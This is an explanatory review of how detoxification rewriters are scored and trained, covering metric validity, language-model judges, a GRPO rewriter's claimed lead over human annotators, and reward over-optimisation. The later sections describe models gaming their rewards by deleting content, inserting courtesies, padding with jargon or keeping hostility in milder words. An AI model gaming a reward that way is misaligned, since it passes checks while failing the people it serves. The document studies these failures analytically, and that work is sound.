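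The new joint score, which combines relative toxicity with weighted similarity and xCOMET, also agreed with human judges better than PAN's 2024 formula did in every language. Removing the similarity component improved the correlations slightly in English, Chinese, Spanish and Ukrainian, but lowered them significantly in Arabic, German and Hindi.

These results are strong evidence that the new scores are better than the old ones, but weaker evidence that the new scores can tell good systems apart. The correlations pool rewrites from all 20 systems, including programs that copy the input or delete words from a list. As in the Russian competition, a score can have a respectable pooled correlation just because it separates the output of those programs from the rest.

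### What should a rewrite be similar to?

For similarity, Protasov and colleagues weighted the comparison with the original at 0.4 and the comparison with the reference at 0.6. This mixture did slightly better than the reference comparison alone in English, Spanish and Ukrainian and slightly worse in five other languages. Most of the differences were insignificant.

Mukherjee and colleagues found a clearer pattern in human ratings of English and Hindi rewrites by GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Mistral and fine-tuned versions of BART. Embedding similarity to the original correlated more strongly with ratings of meaning (Pearson correlation of 0.28 in English and 0.59 in Hindi) than similarity to the reference did (0.18 and 0.30). One likely reason is that people rate meaning by comparing the rewrite with the original, so they have no reason to mark down a faithful rewrite for wording that differs from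 the reference.

Measuring a rewrite's similarity to the original penalises the removal of an insult and can miss a reversed claim, because the score does not distinguish the changes the task requires from other changes.

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) investigated why such scores nevertheless seem to work. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, they benchmarked eight measures of content preservation for style transfer in general. Ordinary similarity measures correlated reasonably well with human judgement on existing datasets. But after building a test set better suited to the question, the researchers concluded that a measure of content preservation has to take the intended style change into account. A decent correlation can therefore result from test data with too few difficult cases.

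### Language models as judges

A language model can take the style change into account because its instructions can describe the task. For example, in their published prompts for the task of changing a sentence's sentiment, Mukherjee and colleagues told the model to consider only the information in the two sentences and ignore the intended change in sentiment.

The table compares GPT-4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B with the usual automatic measures for evaluating detoxification. It gives their Pearson correlations with human ratings, first for English and then for Hindi.

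| Quality | Usual measure | Its correlation | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxicity | Classifier's verdict | 0.36 / 0.38 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Meaning | Embedding similarity to the original | 0.28 / 0.59 | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.25 / 0.28 |
| Fluency | GPT-2 perplexity | 0.06 / 0.17 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.16 / −0.01 |
| Overall | Combination of existing measures | −0.04 / 0.07 | 0.65 / 0.62 | 0.18 / 0.27 |

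GPT-4 was far better than the classifier at judging toxicity and much better than the combined measure at judging overall quality. Its advantage was smaller on meaning, where simple embedding similarity beat it in Hindi, and it was poor at judging fluency. Llama's results show that language models don't always agree with people. GPT-4's correlation with human toxicity judgments in English fell from 0.74 to 0.61 when it had to give a yes-or-no verdict instead of a rating from 1 to 5.

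The combined measure's near-zero result doesn't apply directly to J, because Mukherjee and colleagues took a geometric mean and used perplexity for fluency, and the PAN competitions did neither. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried combinations of newer measures, choosing the components and weights using the same human ratings they tested against. Even with that advantage, the best combination reached only 0.41 in English.

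Protasov and colleagues compared their new scores with six language-model judges, including GPT-4.1 mini and versions of Llama and DeepSeek. The table lists the languages in which they reported that either the scores or the judges did better.

| Quality | New automatic score ahead | Language model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxicity | Chinese | The other eight languages |
| Meaning | Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German, Hindi | English, Russian, Spanish |
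| Fluency | Amharic, Chinese, English | Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Ukrainian |
| Joint score | All except Russian and Spanish | Russian, Spanish |

As in Mukherjee and colleagues' study, language models were strongest at judging toxicity. A hybrid therefore used GPT-4.1 mini to judge toxicity and xCOMET to score fluency and meaning. It improved the correlation with the human joint score in five languages, including English.

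However, the advantage didn't carry over to a second set of ratings. The relative classifier score matched the human toxicity ratings better than both language models tested on the 2022 Russian competition data, although nearly every language model had beaten it on the Russian part of the PAN data. The hybrid also did worse than the fully automatic joint score. Both datasets contain Russian social media posts, but they differ in the systems that wrote the rewrites and in how the raters were questioned.

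Fine-tuning can also bring a judge's scores closer to human ratings. Dementieva and colleagues trained their 2025 judge, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, on the 12,279 pairs mentioned above and tested it on another 4,320 from PAN 2024. In most languages, it agreed with human ratings of toxicity and meaning better than larger models that were only prompted, so the same model's weak results in Mukherjee and colleagues' study were not the best it could do. Fine-tuning failed for fluency because the labels were so lopsided that the model learned to rate everything as fluent. No prompted model reached a correlation of 0.35 with human fluency ratings in any language.

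The test favoured the fine-tuned judge because its training and test pairs came partly from the same 2024 competition, so it had probably seen other rewrites by the systems it was tested on. Without a human ranking in 2025, nobody could check whether its accuracy carried over to new systems. All the judges in these studies are models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may agree with people more closely.

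### What evidence would settle the question

Different uses of a score require different kinds of agreement with human judges, so no single correlation can show that a score is good enough. A score used to rank systems on a leaderboard has to put the same system first as people do. Researchers could test this by taking pairs of systems with clearly different human ratings and counting how often the system people rated higher also gets the better score. The test should use systems that played no part in designing the score, including close competitors with different writing styles.

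The human ratings also have to be precise enough to distinguish the systems. Suppose people would approve 60% of one system's rewrites and 65% of another's. If people rate each system on a separate sample of 100 sentences, the difference in approval rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is larger than the real gap. Reducing the 95% margin of error on that difference to 5 points would take around 700 sentences per system, or fewer if both systems are rated on the same sentences and tend to fail on the same ones.

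A score used to choose among candidate rewrites, or to reward a model during training, must match human judgments of different rewrites of the same sentence. The correlations above compare rewrites of many different sentences, some of which are much easier to detoxify than others. A score that only reflected how easy the original was would correlate with human ratings but would be useless for choosing between two rewrites of the same insult. A better test would give people several rewrites of each toxic sentence, ask them to choose the best, and count how often their choice also has the best score. If the score is used as a reward, researchers would have to repeat the test during training, because the rewriter's output changes.

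Correlation can't support absolute claims, such as "95% of this system's rewrites are harmless", because a score that is always 0.2 too high still correlates perfectly with the truth. Such claims require a calibrated classifier, meaning that people should find about 90% of the rewrites that score about 0.9 non-toxic. Researchers would need to check calibration on rewritten text rather than ordinary comments, and separately for each language and dialect the claim covers.

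## What it shows when a trained rewriter outscores human rewriters

In 2025, Yu and colleagues trained a rewriter that scored 69.61 out of 100 on the ParaDetox test set, using the joint score J, compared with 65.36 for the human reference rewrites. They wrote that their method "outperforms human annotators across all four metrics". The model may rewrite better than people do, or J may give higher scores to the model's style of writing. The training method and the separate components of J help distinguish these explanations.

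### How Yu and colleagues trained the rewriter

The starting models were Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, two open language models that already follow instructions. Such models often refuse to rewrite abusive text, or rewrite so much of it that the meaning changes.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate examples. Yu and colleagues sampled 2,186 pairs, 20% of the ParaDetox training data. They used Sentence-BERT, a model that produces sentence embeddings, to measure how similar each human rewrite was to its original. Dropping pairs with a similarity below 0.5 left 2,011.

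The second stage used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train the rewriter on all the toxic sentences in the training set, without their human rewrites. Instead of using a value model as PPO does, GRPO generates several answers to the same input and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* divides the method into four steps: generating the answers, computing their advantages, estimating the KL divergence and computing the loss.

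Each rewrite earned this reward:

R = λ · NonToxic(rewrite) + Sim(original, rewrite)

NonToxic is a classifier's probability that the rewrite is non-toxic, Sim is the embedding similarity between the rewrite and the original, and λ is the weight given to non-toxicity. The model generated four candidates for each toxic sentence. To make the candidates differ, Yu and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 2.0, which makes unlikely words much more probable than usual.

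A candidate's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_j = (R_j − mean) / standard deviation

The table works this out for four candidates with invented scores.

| Candidate | NonToxic | Sim | Reward, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, but most of the content is gone | 0.99 | 0.40 | 1.39 | −0.68 | 0.54 |
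| Clean and close to the original | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.80 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| Nearly a copy, still toxic | 0.30 | 0.98 | 1.28 | −1.21 | −1.72 |
| Fairly clean, partly reworded | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.65 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

With λ at 1, the mean reward is 1.53 and the standard deviation is about 0.206. The first candidate's advantage is (1.39 − 1.53) / 0.206, or −0.68, so training makes it less likely. Training reinforces the second candidate most.

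Yu and colleagues' best model used a λ of 5. At that value, the first candidate's advantage becomes positive and even exceeds that of the fourth candidate, which kept far more of the content. When one candidate in the group is still toxic, almost any clean text scores well by comparison.

The balance shifts again once the model reliably writes clean text. If all four candidates have the same NonToxic score, λ cancels out and only similarity affects the advantages. Similarities of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies these small differences, so training strongly favours staying close to the original's wording.

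Every word in a candidate gets the candidate's advantage, *A*. Yu and colleagues then clip each word's objective, *l*, with PPO's formula. Their ratio, *r*, divides the word's probability under the model in training by its probability under the fine-tuned starting model, whereas PPO normally divides by the probability just before the update. They use the same *r* for the KL penalty:

D = r − 1 − log r

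*D* is 0 if the probability hasn't changed, 0.31 if it has doubled and 0.19 if it has halved. The loss averages over the words of each candidate and then over the *k* candidates:

L = −(1/k) Σ_j (1/|o_j|) Σ_t (l_jt − β D_jt)

where |o_j| is the length of candidate *j* and β sets the strength of the penalty.

### Similarity accounts for nearly all of the lead

Yu and colleagues scored the results with the original ParaDetox measures, which compare each rewrite with the toxic sentence rather than with a reference. BART in this table is the model Logacheva and colleagues trained on ParaDetox and released.

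| Source of the rewrites | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 95.53 | 77.33 | 88.23 | 65.36 |
| Llama, SFT then GRPO | 95.98 | 82.39 | 88.38 | 69.61 |
| Qwen, SFT then GRPO | 93.74 | 83.93 | 87.33 | 68.26 |
| Llama, SFT on all pairs | 86.14 | 83.12 | 93.14 | 65.36 |
| Qwen, SFT on all pairs | 90.31 | 83.05 | 90.16 | 66.94 |
| BART | 90.31 | 85.77 | 88.97 | 67.83 |

On the 671-sentence test set, Llama's lead over people amounts to three sentences in style accuracy and one in fluency. Its lead in similarity is about five points. Multiplying the three human averages gives 65.2. Replacing the human similarity score with Llama's raises the product to 69.4, and replacing the other two as well adds only 0.5. J differs slightly from these products because it multiplies the scores sentence by sentence. The Qwen model trails the human references in style accuracy and fluency,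 and outscores them overall only because of similarity.

The three extra non-toxic sentences mean very little, because the classifier was probably wrong about most of the 30 references it rejected. Logacheva and colleagues had inspected the test set by hand to exclude rewrites that were still toxic.

Although similarity was part of the reward, the table doesn't show that GRPO produced the lead by raising it. Llama already had a similarity of 83.12 after ordinary fine-tuning on human rewrites, and the GRPO version scored slightly lower. GRPO seems to have added about ten points of style accuracy while reducing fluency by almost five points. The comparison isn't exact, because the GRPO model started from a fifth of the pairs and the other model learned from all of them. Still, the similarity reward probably helped by stopping the model from sacrificing meaning to make the text cleaner.

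BART, trained without reinforcement learning, also outscored the people whose rewrites it learned from. It removed less toxicity than they did but stayed closer to the originals, which gave it a higher J score. A model can therefore beat the human references on J just by imitating them and editing a little less.

### What each stage contributed, and how stable the result is

Yu and colleagues also tested Llama with parts of the training removed. With only a prompt, it refused to rewrite 278 of the 671 sentences. Refusals counted as failures, and its J was 30.16. Of the 393 rewrites it produced, 391 passed the toxicity classifier, but their average similarity was only 52.44. The untrained model's low score came mainly from refusing too often and rewording too much, not from toxic output.

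GRPO without fine-tuning cut the refusals to 99 and raised similarity to 70.24, giving a J of 52.73. Here the similarity reward appears to have changed how the model wrote. Fine-tuning on unfiltered pairs before GRPO raised J to 67.61, and filtering the pairs raised it to 69.61.

The reported differences between filter thresholds are hard to believe. A similarity threshold of 0.4 left 2,094 pairs and gave a J of 64.53, which is worse than no filter and below the human references. Raising the threshold to 0.5 removed another 83 pairs and raised J by five points. At 0.6, J fell to 67.05. Yu and colleagues attribute the pattern to noisy pairs at the low threshold and a loss of difficult examples at the high one. Random variation between training runs seems at least as likely, and they report only one result per setting.

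Yu and colleagues tested nine settings, varying the threshold, λ and the share of pairs used for fine-tuning, and the model they present is the best of the nine. It leads the human references by 4.3 points. The other eight average about 67.1, a lead of 1.7 points, and only one of them beat BART. If Yu and colleagues picked the settings by these test scores, the best score is probably partly due to luck.

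Their explanation of why more fine-tuning data didn't help is also doubtful. J fell to 67.29 with 30% of the pairs, and they suggest that the model then wrote groups of equally good candidates, whose advantages are all zero. That happens when answers are scored only as right or wrong. This reward is continuous, so exact ties should be rare, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies any remaining differences.

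### Better at keeping meaning, or closer to the wording?

Some human references lose meaning, so a model could improve on them. The writers were crowd workers, whom Logacheva and colleagues paid two cents for a page of five sentences. Yu and colleagues' prompt for the few-shot baselines includes an example pair that is presumably human-written. The original is a complaint that the Catholic Church welcomes an unrepentant rapist more readily than a married gay man. The rewrite, "The church is full of unrighteous people", omits this comparison, which was the point of the original.

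Human ratings also suggest that models can match these writers. In the English part of PAN 2024, Dementieva and colleagues had people rate the references alongside the competing systems. Three systems scored slightly higher than the references: team cake's, one built on GPT-3.5, and the PPO-trained ToxiCleanse RL. With 100 sentences, the scores are too close to establish that any system was better than the references, but the three were clearly not much worse. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini performed about as well as the human annotators when it replaced them in the ParaDetox procedure.

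A higher SIM doesn't necessarily mean better preserved meaning. Every ParaDetox reference had passed a human check of its meaning, yet the references averaged only 77. Workers often corrected typos, punctuation and capital letters or replaced slang with standard English, all of which can lower similarity without changing the meaning. One worker turned "dude ham sandwich is the good sh*t" into "The ham sandwich, buddy, is the bomb," which keeps the enthusiasm but few of the original words.

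Logacheva and colleagues' human evaluation allows a direct check on SIM, although their assessors did not rate the references.

| System | SIM | Rewrites that people said kept the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of rude words | 0.93 | 44.5% |
| BART trained on ParaDetox | 0.86 | 92.5% |
| BART trained on filtered machine paraphrases | 0.81 | 70.5% |
| CondBERT | 0.77 | 25.0% |
| ParaGeDi | 0.71 | 41.5% |

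SIM has some value here, since both BART models beat CondBERT and ParaGeDi on both measures. But the deletion program has the highest SIM even though it kept the meaning less than half the time. When two sources edit differently, the one that scores five points higher on SIM could easily be the one that preserves meaning less often.

The people and the model also had different instructions. The ParaDetox workers had to make the text inoffensive and keep its meaning, while Yu and colleagues' prompt also required "structurally and tonally similar phrasing", which is close to what SIM measures. For the new languages in PAN 2025, Dementieva and colleagues told annotators to rephrase toxic words where possible and delete them only as a last resort. People who follow that advice may produce better rewrites with lower similarity.

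A grader with separate categories for tone and content can distinguish a change in tone from a loss of content, which SIM cannot. For the French part of the same dataset, the organisers prompted a Qwen model to compare 600 human rewrites with their originals. It classed 61.6% as a slight change in tone and 24.3% as a reduction in emotional intensity, and found content missing in only 3.3%. These labels come from a single language model, but they suggest that much of what lowers a human rewrite's similarity score is the intended change.

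Logacheva and colleagues found that automatic measures of detoxification also tend to be less reliable for better-performing models, which is a reason for caution when comparing a strong model with people.

The PAN 2024 results show how much a comparison between systems and human rewriters can depend on the scoring formula. On the automatic score, a team beat the human references only in Hindi, with 0.355 against 0.298. Human raters scored the Hindi references well above the best team, at 0.965 against 0.873. In English, Spanish, German, Arabic and Russian, the raters scored at least one team above the references, but the references scored higher on the automatic metric in all five. That metric included ChrF overlap with the reference, so the references got full marks on that component by definition. The ParaDetox formula doesn't give human rewrites this advantage, and it rewards the rewrites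 that stay closest to the original. Lighter editing is therefore a better-supported explanation for Yu and colleagues' result than better preservation of meaning, though both may contribute.

### How separate the test was from the training

Yu and colleagues trained their rewriter with a reward from a BERT model and measured style accuracy with a different classifier, the RoBERTa model that Logacheva and colleagues had trained on half of Jigsaw's data. The two classifiers disagree at least a little. Raising λ from 5 to 7 lowered style accuracy from 95.98 to 95.23, and Yu and colleagues suggest that the reward classifier was more lenient and so couldn't penalise the remaining toxicity.

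The reward and test classifiers have related training data, however. Yu and colleagues trained the reward classifier on "the training set", which presumably means ParaDetox. About 24% of the toxic sentences in ParaDetox came from Jigsaw, so some could also have been in the half of Jigsaw that trained the test classifier. All the toxic sentences in ParaDetox had also passed a filter that used the same kind of RoBERTa model, trained on the other half of Jigsaw. The two classifiers are therefore likely to share some criteria for toxicity. This matters little for the comparison with human rewriters, because style accuracy contributed so little to the trained rewriter's lead.

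If the reward classifier was trained on ParaDetox, its non-toxic examples were probably the human rewrites. In that case, the claim that only 20% of the annotated pairs are needed holds for fine-tuning but not necessarily for the whole method.

More importantly, the similarity measures in the reward and the test share a bias towards light editing, because both compare the rewrite with the toxic original and give a copy the maximum score. The reward used Sentence-BERT, while the test used an embedding model trained on paraphrases. Using two models guards against a rewriter that exploits one model's peculiar errors, but it doesn't remove the shared bias.

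### Tests on other datasets

Yu and colleagues also tested the models, without retraining, on samples from a text detoxification dataset on Hugging Face and from the data for DetoxLLM, an earlier detoxification system.

| Source of the rewrites | DetoxLLM data: STA | SIM | J | Hugging Face data: STA | SIM | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own references | 97.13 | 44.93 | 42.97 | 60.20 | 74.02 | 40.00 |
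| Llama, SFT on all pairs | 64.49 | 78.46 | 44.47 | 86.40 | 83.88 | 68.73 |
| Llama, SFT then GRPO | 71.02 | 83.29 | 51.34 | 89.00 | 85.43 | 72.65 |
| Qwen, SFT on all pairs | 64.49 | 76.45 | 40.57 | 83.20 | 86.02 | 65.60 |
| Qwen, SFT then GRPO | 73.89 | 79.57 | 51.94 | 91.20 | 84.09 | 71.39 |

GRPO raised J by 3.9 to 11.4 points over ordinary fine-tuning for both models on both datasets. This is better evidence for the method than the comparison with people, because in each case both systems are versions of the same language model and edit text in similar ways.

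The leads over the references are less impressive. Yu and colleagues take them as a sign that their method could replace human annotation, but they also report that ChatGPT wrote the DetoxLLM references. On that dataset, the classifier labeled 29% of the trained Llama's rewrites toxic, compared with 3% of the references. Llama won on J because its similarity was much higher, but anyone who wanted inoffensive text might well choose the references. The classifier labeled about 40% of the Hugging Face references toxic, so they were a low standard to beat.

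Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the model has difficulty with web addresses, usernames and emojis, which are common in the DetoxLLM data, and with implicit toxicity, which is rare in its training data.

### Was it the first use of reinforcement learning?

Yu and colleagues claim to be the first to apply GRPO to rewriting toxic text, which is consistent with the earlier work described here. They also claim to be the first to use reinforcement learning for detoxification, but Najafi and colleagues had already trained a rewriter with PPO and a toxicity classifier for PAN 2024. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) had also used reinforcement learning to make a model's own continuations less toxic, a related task in which there is no original meaning to preserve.

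They also describe themselves as the first to optimise detoxification and meaning preservation together. However, Ziegenbein and colleagues (2024) had combined a classifier's score with similarity in much the same way to reward rewrites of inappropriate arguments, though inappropriateness is a broader target than toxicity.

### The human comparison that would decide

Yu and colleagues' preprint of July 2025 reports no human ratings of the rewrites. The abstract of the conference version, published that November under the name GEM, mentions none either. The claim to outperform human annotators is based on the automatic scores.

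A blind comparison could test whether the model's higher score reflects better rewrites. Researchers would show raters each toxic original with the human reference and the model's rewrite, unlabeled and in random order. Raters would choose which version better kept the writer's point, leaving aside the insult, or call it a tie. They would then judge separately whether each version was still offensive and whether it read well. Including BART's rewrites would show whether GRPO improved on imitation in ways that people notice.

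The existing test data would be enough for raters to compare the model's rewrites with the human references. If they chose between the two versions of all 671 sentences, the 95% margin of error on their preference would be about four percentage points, so a 55 to 45 split would be detectable. A clear preference for the model on meaning would support Yu and colleagues' claim. If raters saw no difference or preferred the references, SIM would have been giving the human rewrites lower scores because of their rewording.

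A second experiment could isolate the effect of the instructions by giving new human writers the model's prompt, including the request for similar phrasing, and scoring their rewrites the same way. If similarity rose from 77 to 82 or more, the model's lead would reflect the instructions people were originally given rather than a limit on their ability.

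## What happens to a score once a model is optimised against it

Researchers usually test a toxicity classifier on comments that people wrote with no classifier in mind. But training a rewriter on the classifier's score favours whatever text scores well, and picking the best-scoring of several candidates has a similar effect. Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics, describes the risk: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Machine learning researchers call it over-optimisation when the score keeps rising after the quality it stands for has stopped improving.

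Classifiers can lose accuracy on machine-written text even before anyone optimises against them. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) compared their judgements with Perspective's on 100 web documents and 100 texts generated by GPT-2. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents (correlation 0.83) but only 80% of the generated texts (correlation 0.65). The samples were small, and GPT-2's texts were short fragments, which may be harder to judge.

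### Random errors shrink the gain

Suppose a program generates several candidate rewrites and keeps the one with the highest score. Each candidate has a true quality *Q*, and its score *S* adds an independent random error *E*:

S = Q + E

Let *Q* and *E* both follow normal distributions with a mean of 0. The expected quality of a candidate with score *s* is then:

E[Q | S = s] = s × Var(Q) / [Var(Q) + Var(E)]

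If quality and error both have variance 1, a candidate's true quality is on average half its score. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates scores about 3.5, and its true quality is about 1.8. If the error variance is 3, the top score rises to about 5.0, but only a quarter of that is quality, so the candidate's true quality falls to about 1.3.

| Candidates | Best score, error variance 1 | Its true quality | Best score, error variance 3 | Its true quality | Quality with a perfect grader |
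|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

With the noisier grader, the winning rewrite has a higher score but lower true quality. True quality still rises with the number of candidates under both graders, because a new candidate replaces the current best only if it scores higher, and with independent errors a higher score always means higher expected quality.

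In this example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 for the first grader and 0.5 for the second. Each grader achieves that fraction of the gain a perfect grader would achieve. A grader with a modest correlation can therefore still be useful for choosing among rewrites, as long as its errors are random.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error in the score does no harm if it is the same for every output, because the ranking of the outputs doesn't change.

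### Systematic errors can reverse it

Optimisation can make rewrites worse when the error depends on something the rewriter can learn to produce. Suppose a politeness classifier adds 0.4 to a request's score for every courteous phrase. Readers like the first two phrases, but find any more than that increasingly insincere. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Courteous phrases added | Change in score | Change in true quality |
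|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| 2 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| 3 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| 4 | +1.6 | 0 |
| 5 | +2.0 | −0.5 |

If people rarely use more than two polite phrases in a request, a test on ordinary requests would show score and quality rising together. But a rewriter trained on the score would get its highest reward for the version with five, which is worse than the version with none.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call a failure "extremal" if it appears only when optimisation pushes text outside the range of the grader's training data. Their example is a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. If longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

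They also describe a "causal" failure, in which a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Polite requests often include thanks partly because the people who write them are considerate, but adding thanks to an insult doesn't make the insult considerate.

Reward models can learn shortcuts. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A politeness classifier could easily do the same, and the one used in Polite-RL relied heavily on the word "sorry".

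### The over-optimisation curve

To find out when optimisation stops helping, researchers need a measure of true quality at every stage. Human ratings would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the language model's answers.

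They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, they trained the model with PPO. They measured how far each method had moved the model's output from its starting point as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-*n*, the divergence follows directly from the number of answers:

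KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell. These formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here *R* is the gain in gold score, α reflects how quickly the gain grows at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at *d* = 2, which takes about 150 answers, and return to zero at *d* = 4, which takes about 24 million. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it predicted results for up to 60,000.

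Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using a larger language model to write the answers hardly moved the peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failures, since independent errors alone would not produce one.

We can't tell from the experiment where the peak lies for a detoxification model. The gold model was only a stand-in for people, and the task was answering instructions. The proxies were also trained on answers from the kind of model they were later used to optimise, whereas most toxicity classifiers are trained on forum comments. Rewrites are unfamiliar to such a classifier from the start, which could make the peak come earlier.

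Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of training data. They model optimisation as a choice among normally distributed candidates, much like the selection example above, and prove an upper limit:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

*K* is the KL divergence the model is allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of true quality. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. More data raises it slowly. If *p* is 1%, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit set by the data from about 3.3σ to 3.9σ.

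The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain grew roughly with the square root of log *M*, as predicted, although log *M* itself fitted almost as well. The theory assumes that the comparisons reflect true quality apart from random noise, so it gives no reason to trust a toxicity classifier whose labels consistently misjudge a dialect, however many labels there are.

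### The curve does not always look the same

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a rise and then a fall in quality as inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-*n*. That can't hold for every imperfect score, because quality never falls in the selection example. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists four possible patterns: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline then a recovery. Which one occurs depends on how the score's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

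In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the reward and a separate gold score rose together until about step 240 of training, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The reward then climbed to 72% while the gold score fell by a few points. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

A legal reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) got worse much sooner. Its accuracy fell from 50% after 15 training steps to 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while its reward rose. On a larger test of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only four earlier errors. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The model had learned to imitate the style of legal writing, and the reward evidently did not distinguish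 this from legal reasoning.

### What human raters found after strong detoxification

The closest test in detoxification comes from Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They worked with a language model that continues a text, not one that rewrites it, and tried three ways to make it less toxic:

- removing web pages with high Perspective scores from the training data
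- generating up to four continuations and using a separate toxicity classifier to choose one
- steering the model's internal state with a classifier as it wrote

The methods greatly reduced Perspective's toxicity scores. Given 25 attempts at each prompt, the original model produced at least one continuation scoring above 0.5 for 44% of harmless prompts and 87% of toxic ones. With all three methods combined, those figures fell to 1% and 8%.

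They then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per setting, choosing many with high scores. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the raters judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores suggested, and the gap widened as detoxification got stronger. After the strongest detoxification, most of the continuations that Perspective rated as probably toxic were false alarms. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

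False alarms can come to outnumber correct flags even if the classifier doesn't change. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, 100 of them toxic, and a classifier flags 90% of the toxic texts and 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 texts correctly and 18 wrongly. If detoxification leaves only five toxic texts in 1,000, the classifier flags four or five correctly and about 20 wrongly. Lowering the score further then mostly removes harmless text.

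The strictest filter also harmed the model in a way that the toxicity score doesn't measure. It kept only 22% of the training documents, and the model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Human raters noticed almost no change in how grammatical or comprehensible the text was.

Style transfer systems can easily satisfy a style classifier without making the text more useful to readers. *Self-Supervised Knowledge Assimilation for Expert-Layman Text Style Transfer* (Xu, Saxon and colleagues, 2021) studied systems that translate between medical jargon and plain language. It found that a system could raise its classifier score by adding random words typical of the target style, such as "patient" for expert text and "people" for lay text, which did not help readers understand the sentence. Of the eight systems compared, the one with the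 highest style accuracy (0.66) had the lowest overall success rate with human raters (6.8%). Medical jargon is a different problem from abuse, but any classifier that relies on individual words has the same weakness.

Detoxification has its own example in the Russian competition entry that learned from high-scoring artificial examples and came last with human judges.

### How a rewrite can score well and still fail

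A rewriter rewarded only for non-toxicity can score well without preserving the message. In the extreme case, it could replace every insult with the same pleasant sentence. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system entered in the PAN 2025 competition that sometimes did this.

Their system marks toxic words using a word list, then rewrites the sentence with a version of mT0, a multilingual language model. If a toxicity classifier gives the result a probability of toxicity above 0.5, the model rewrites it again. The researchers report that this check improved some rewrites but caused others to degenerate into generic text. The table shows several of their examples, with the strongest word masked.

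| Original | Rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "You're a b***h and you know it" | "You know it." | The main content is gone |
| Various insults | "Please be kind" | A courtesy has replaced the message |
| "worthless scum like you" | "People like you can't keep vandalizing it." | The hostility remains in milder words, with an invented accusation |
| "You're an idiot" | "You're wrong." | The researchers count this as a success |

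Deleting content improves a toxicity score because it leaves fewer words for the classifier to flag. Adding courtesies improves the score if the classifier associates them with harmless comments. Hostility rephrased without swear words passes because classifiers detect swear words far better than contempt. The same weaknesses can help people get abuse past automatic moderation.

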